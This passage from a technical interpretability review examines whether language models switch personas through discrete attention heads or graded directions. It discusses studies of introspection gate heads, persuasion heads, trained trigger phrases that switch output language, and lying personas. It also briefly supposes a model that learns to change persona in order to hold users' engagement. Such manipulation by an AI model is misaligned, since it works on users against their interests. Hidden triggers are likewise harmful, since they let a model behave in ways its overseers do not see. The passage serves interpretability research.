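These curves need to be plotted separately for each question. If every question has a sharp threshold but at a different strength, the average curve looks gradual. A graded direction can also produce a flip rate that looks like a threshold, because most answers may flip within a narrow range of strengths when most questions have similar starting margins.

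The result also depends on where the blending happens. In the saturated attention head described earlier, the weight on the persona word falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025 as the attention score changes, but it is still 0.953 a quarter of the way along. Blending the head's inputs would reveal this threshold, but blending its outputs wouldn't, because the output at $t = 1$ already contains the changed attention. A researcher should therefore blend at both places. Even then, a threshold alone is weak evidence of a switch, because any head with sharp attention can show one.

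Attribution patching uses only the slope at $t = 0$, so it favours graded mechanisms and can miss a switch entirely. For the graded direction in the table, its estimate of −3.5 is exactly right. For the switch, the estimate is −0.003 because the curve starts out almost flat, and by symmetry the slope at the other end is just as small. Zhang and Wang's reliability score would be about 10 here, far above their cut-off of 0.3, so it is worth computing for the low-scoring heads. It is also worth actually patching whole layers of heads and looking for any layer whose measured effect is much larger than the sum of its heads' estimates.

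### Heads that turn a report on and off

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a switch in recent work in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, though their experiment involves no personas. They gave models a list of ten labelled words. In some runs they added a vector representing a concept to the model's internal state at one of the words, and in others they changed nothing, but the text was always the same. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none", so it had two modes of answering, much like Yes and No.

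For each model, they selected two sets of 32 "gate heads" from the middle layers. The gate-on set had to make the model name a position in a clean run, using outputs from an altered run. The gate-off set had to make it answer "none" in an altered run, using outputs from a clean one. They chose the heads in each set jointly by gradient descent, rather than by attribution patching, and tested them with full activation patching at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the models named a position, right or wrong:

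| Model | Clean run | Clean run with gate-on heads patched | Altered run with gate-off heads patched | Altered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.6% | 41.8% | 18.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 69.3% | 39.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 62.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |

The gate-on heads closed 60% to 86% of the difference between the two kinds of run, and the gate-off heads closed 85% to 94%. Zou and colleagues chose the heads using the digits 0 to 9 as labels, but the same heads also worked with letters, number words and shuffled labels. This meets the second condition, but only for this task.

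The first condition is less certain, because each direction has its own set of heads. The two sets share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 18 in Gemma. Random picks from the layers searched would share on average about 5 in Qwen and 8 in each of the other two, so the overlap is larger than chance but far from complete. Separate sets don't rule out a single mechanism, because patching in opposite directions can pick out different heads, as in the earlier AND and OR examples. The training also differed, since only the gate-on search held some later heads' attention on the altered word. An obvious next test is to patch only the shared heads, in both directions.

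Thirty-two heads are only 2.8% to 4.2% of all the heads in these models, but in Llama and Gemma they are a quarter of the 128 heads in the layers searched. Zou and colleagues also tried smaller sets, but 32 was the smallest size tested at which the chosen heads clearly beat random ones in both directions in all three models. An influence spread over that many heads looks more like a graded direction than a compact switch. Partial patches could help decide between the two, but the gate experiments replaced each head's output completely or not at all.

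A random vector of the same length as the concept vector produced no more reports than a clean run. This is some evidence against damage, because it shows the models weren't simply reacting to any large disturbance. But this comparison covers only the added vector, not the patching of the heads, and the experiments didn't test whether the patches affected other abilities.

A second group of heads, the "router heads", determined which position the model named. Each model has one or two, in a single later layer. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues started from a clean run, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with a different word altered. The models named the word altered in the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials, and the word altered in the gate heads' run in only 3% to 5%. When the researchers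 instead forced the router heads to attend to a word the researchers had chosen, Qwen named that word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. There were ten possible words, so simply damaging the model would not produce the chosen one this often.

A persona experiment could make the same distinction. One group of heads might determine whether the model lies, and another might select which false answer it gives. The two are hard to separate with Yes/No questions, which have only one false answer, so it would be useful to add questions with several wrong answers.

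### Persuasion that reroutes attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* that rerouting can account for most of a changed answer. They gave models from four families multiple-choice questions, with or without a passage arguing for a wrong option. For questions where the passage had changed the answer, they used full activation patching to restore values from the run without the passage, one component at a time. Most components had almost no effect, but one or a few heads in the middle layers had a large effect. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17 was the most important.

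This head copies the option it attends to. When Sun and colleagues replaced only its attention pattern, without changing the values it copies from, the probability of the correct option rose by 42 percentage points on average. Replacing the head's entire output raised that probability by 47 points, so the attention pattern accounts for about nine tenths of the effect.

Sun and colleagues also found that a single direction in the representations of the option tokens largely determines which option the later head attends to. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and then change the options' values along that direction. When they patched those earlier layers but held the later head's attention fixed, most of the change in the answer disappeared, which is the result expected under rerouting in the table of tests.

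The output of head 24 also appears to jump. Projected onto three dimensions, its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion works, the output moves from the correct option's corner to the target's, and when it fails, the output stays where it was. Each prompt contains a single dose of persuasion, so this pattern doesn't show whether the output would cross a threshold or change gradually as the dose on one question increased. Sun and colleagues pushed the routing direction by varying amounts, and the favoured option won more often as the push grew. But they measured the share of questions on which it won, and that share could rise because each question has a sharp threshold at a different strength or because the response is gradual.

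These heads meet the other conditions fairly well. A small trained correction to how they read the options raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and left at least 95% of the answers to clean prompts unchanged. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. On a second task, choosing the best of four web pages, a correction trained for that task preserved only 68% to 82% of the choices on ordinary prompts.

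These heads also select the answer when nobody is persuading the model, so it would be misleading to call them a persuasion switch. One of them, layer 17, head 24, has the same number as the router head that Zou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. If the numbering is the same and the two Llama models are as closely related as their names suggest, the same head helps choose among quiz options and among ten words in an introspection test. It would then probably be a general tool for picking an item from a list.

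A persona experiment with the instruction "Answer Yes or No" might find the same kind of head, because both words are in the prompt for it to copy. Removing the words from the instruction, or replacing them with labels such as 1 and 2, would show how much of the flip depends on copying.

### A trigger that switches the language

Researchers have to infer whether a model contains a switch between personas. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers deliberately trained in a switch between languages. In these Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, one sequence of three Latin words changes the output from English to French, and another changes it to German.

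Lasnier and colleagues used full activation patching to rank heads. They copied each head's average output after a real trigger into a prompt with a fake one, and measured how much this raised the probability of the French or German continuation. They made a second ranking by comparing ordinary prompts in French or German with prompts in English. The top-ten lists from the two rankings shared 3 to 6 heads, which is a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. Lists chosen at random would rarely share even one head.

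Even a deliberately trained switch doesn't have its own set of heads. The trigger's representation forms in the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers, but the trigger then acts partly through heads that represent the output language even without it. The lists of heads for French and German also overlapped. For a given language, the vectors that the most widely shared head wrote after the trigger and in ordinary text had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to 0.80, while its vectors for the two languages were closer to perpendicular. The language therefore depends on what these heads write, which a list of head numbers can't show.

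Ablating the shared heads made German text much harder to predict, with or without a trigger, but made no significant difference for French in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default mode for these models, which were trained on a lot of French text.

Personas could have the same asymmetry. If a chat model falls back on its usual Assistant persona whenever it loses information about its role, ablating a few heads could turn a lying persona into the Assistant, but no ablation would do the reverse. A researcher who used only ablation would then find a switch that works in one direction. Patching the heads' outputs from the lying persona into the Assistant's run tests the other direction.

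### A continuous axis of characters

Two personas are too few to show whether the model represents intermediate ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions each time. For each role, they averaged the residual stream over the responses in which the model played it convincingly, then looked for the main directions in which these averages differed.

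The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. It runs from fantastical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default Assistant is close to the reviewer and consultant end, and the remaining roles are spread out in between. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over all fully played roles, which gives a similar direction.

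They also pushed the models along this axis during text generation. A slight push away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on a role completely, to the point of no longer identifying as an AI. A stronger push produced a mystical or theatrical style. The balance between the two effects varied by model. A switch with only two positions would not be expected to produce the second effect, because pushing further should change nothing once the persona had switched.

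The spread of roles is good evidence for a graded direction, but it doesn't exclude thresholds. Each role's position is an average over many responses. If a role produced Assistant-like text in half of them and a full performance in the other half, its average would be in the middle even if no single response was. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging "fully" and "somewhat" role-playing responses separately. Plotting one role's individual responses would directly test for a threshold.

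The axis also describes how characters differ in general, but two particular personas may differ mainly in some other way. An honest adviser and a dishonest one could both be close to the Assistant end. To test whether the axis affects a Yes/No answer, a researcher can take the dot product of the logit difference's gradient and the axis direction, then multiply it by the distance between the two personas along the axis. This is attribution patching applied to a direction instead of a head. If the result is far smaller than the persona gap, the axis probably doesn't explain why the two answers differ, though a real patch should confirm this.

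### What the persona selection model claims

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model to explain where these characters come from. In this theory, a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text written by and about them. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues don't claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how completely it explains the behavior of AI assistants.

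The theory describes characters rather than attention heads, so it neither predicts a switch nor provides evidence against one. If a prompt acts as evidence about who is speaking, each clue can add a steady amount to the log-odds of one character over another, and that character's probability then follows an S-shaped curve as clues accumulate. A sudden change of persona would therefore fit the theory even if the model had no dedicated switching mechanism.

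Marks and colleagues discuss several views of what else the model might contain. On the "operating system" view, the model only simulates characters and has no goals of its own. On the "router" view, post-training may add a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to change persona until one holds the user's attention, even if none of the personas has that goal. A set of heads that met all four conditions would fit the router view but wouldn't establish it, because a mechanism can follow a role instruction without pursuing a goal.

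The Assistant Axis bears more directly on the theory than the other findings in this section, and Marks and colleagues cite it in support. Gemma's main directions were almost the same before post-training as after, which suggests that post-training picks a region of an existing space of characters. However, Lu and colleagues measured the earlier version of Gemma on text written by the chat version. The match shows that the earlier version represents the differences between the characters in that text, but not that it would write as those characters itself.

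The language triggers support the theory by analogy, because a newly trained behaviour again reuses existing components. This support is weaker because the triggers involve a language rather than a character, and because the developers inserted them during pre-training. The experiments on gate heads and persuasion heads have little bearing on the theory, because neither changes the persona. The honest and lying experiments do change it, but finding a few influential heads is compatible with every version of the theory.

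### Does the activation carry the persona into another prompt?

Even strong evidence that a head matters may not show what it carries. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four findings about a head:

- removing it harms a behaviour;
- a simple classifier can read the relevant information from its activation;
- restoring the activation in the same prompt repairs the harm;
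- moving the activation to another prompt changes what the model does there.

Quirke tested heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short tasks such as arithmetic and comparing numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about clock times by 1.9, compared with at most 0.5 on the other tasks. The leading head looked like a good candidate for carrying the requested operation. Restoring its activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the harm.

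Quirke then moved this head's activation from a question that required adding times to one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the answer that addition would give rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The activation had carried something general about the prompt rather than information specific to addition. All eight heads or sets of heads in Quirke's main comparison that could repair the harm in this way failed this transfer test.

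The equivalent control for personas is a donor prompt that describes the same persona in different words. Copying outputs from "You are a dishonest assistant" into a run with "You are a lying assistant" shouldn't change the answer. If it shifts the logit difference as much as copying from an honest prompt does, the heads aren't carrying information about honesty.

This objection has two replies. First, a persona swap already attempts a transfer, because the two prompts ask for different behaviour. Second, some of the evidence on lying is stronger than Quirke's cases. Yang and colleagues changed honest answers using outputs averaged over many lying prompts, which can't have carried the wording of any one prompt.

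The other reply, which Quirke partly makes himself, is that a failed transfer doesn't prove that no transferable state exists. He checked his method with a vector known to represent a task. In Qwen, adding this vector to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but adding it to a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task left the rate at zero. Persona experiments are usually closer to the second, harder case, because the recipient's prompt still describes persona A. If patching fails there, a useful follow-up is to patch the same outputs into a prompt with no role description.

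### Different heads, same flip

If several sets of heads can flip the same answer, calling any one of them the switch is hard to justify. The gate-on and gate-off sets differ by almost half, and Quirke cites earlier work in which most of the heads with the largest causal effects did not represent a task consistently across prompts.

However, different sets may act through a common later component. In the persuasion experiments, the earlier heads mattered mainly because they changed where the later decision heads attended. One can test for this by patching each set while holding the suspected later component at its original value. If both sets lose their effect, the later component is a better candidate for the switch. If neither does, the sets may reach the same answer independently, which is closer to a graded or redundant mechanism.

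### Can a patch use a pathway that is normally inactive?

A researcher can also patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole vector. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this can change the output through a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the behaviour under study.

For example, suppose a head's output is (1, 0) under persona A and (−1, 0) under persona B. Only the first entry differs between the personas, and no later component uses it. The second entry is zero under both, but changing it would affect the answer. Let persona A's logit difference be $1 + 2y$, where $y$ is the second entry. Because $y = 0$, the model answers Yes by a margin of 1.

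Patching only the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives the output persona B's value along that direction, which changes the output from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The logit difference falls from +1 to −1 and the answer flips to No, although this head has nothing to do with the difference between the personas. Replacing the whole output with persona B's (−1, 0) leaves the logit difference at +1.

Attribution patching gives the same results here, −2 for the diagonal direction and zero for the whole head. It therefore doesn't correct the error, but comparing the two estimates reveals it. Whole-head patches avoid this particular problem, though they can still produce combinations of activations that never occur together in an ordinary run.

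In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of this "illusion" also covers reasonable explanations, and that the cases found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The definition matters because a direction that the model uses may also have a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't discredit the direction.

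In a persona experiment, the dispute matters mainly for directions trained to flip the answer, because training can select any pathway that works, including one the model doesn't normally use. A direction is more credible if patching the whole head also flips the answer. In Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiment, replacing the head's entire output also restored the correct answer, which supports their result.
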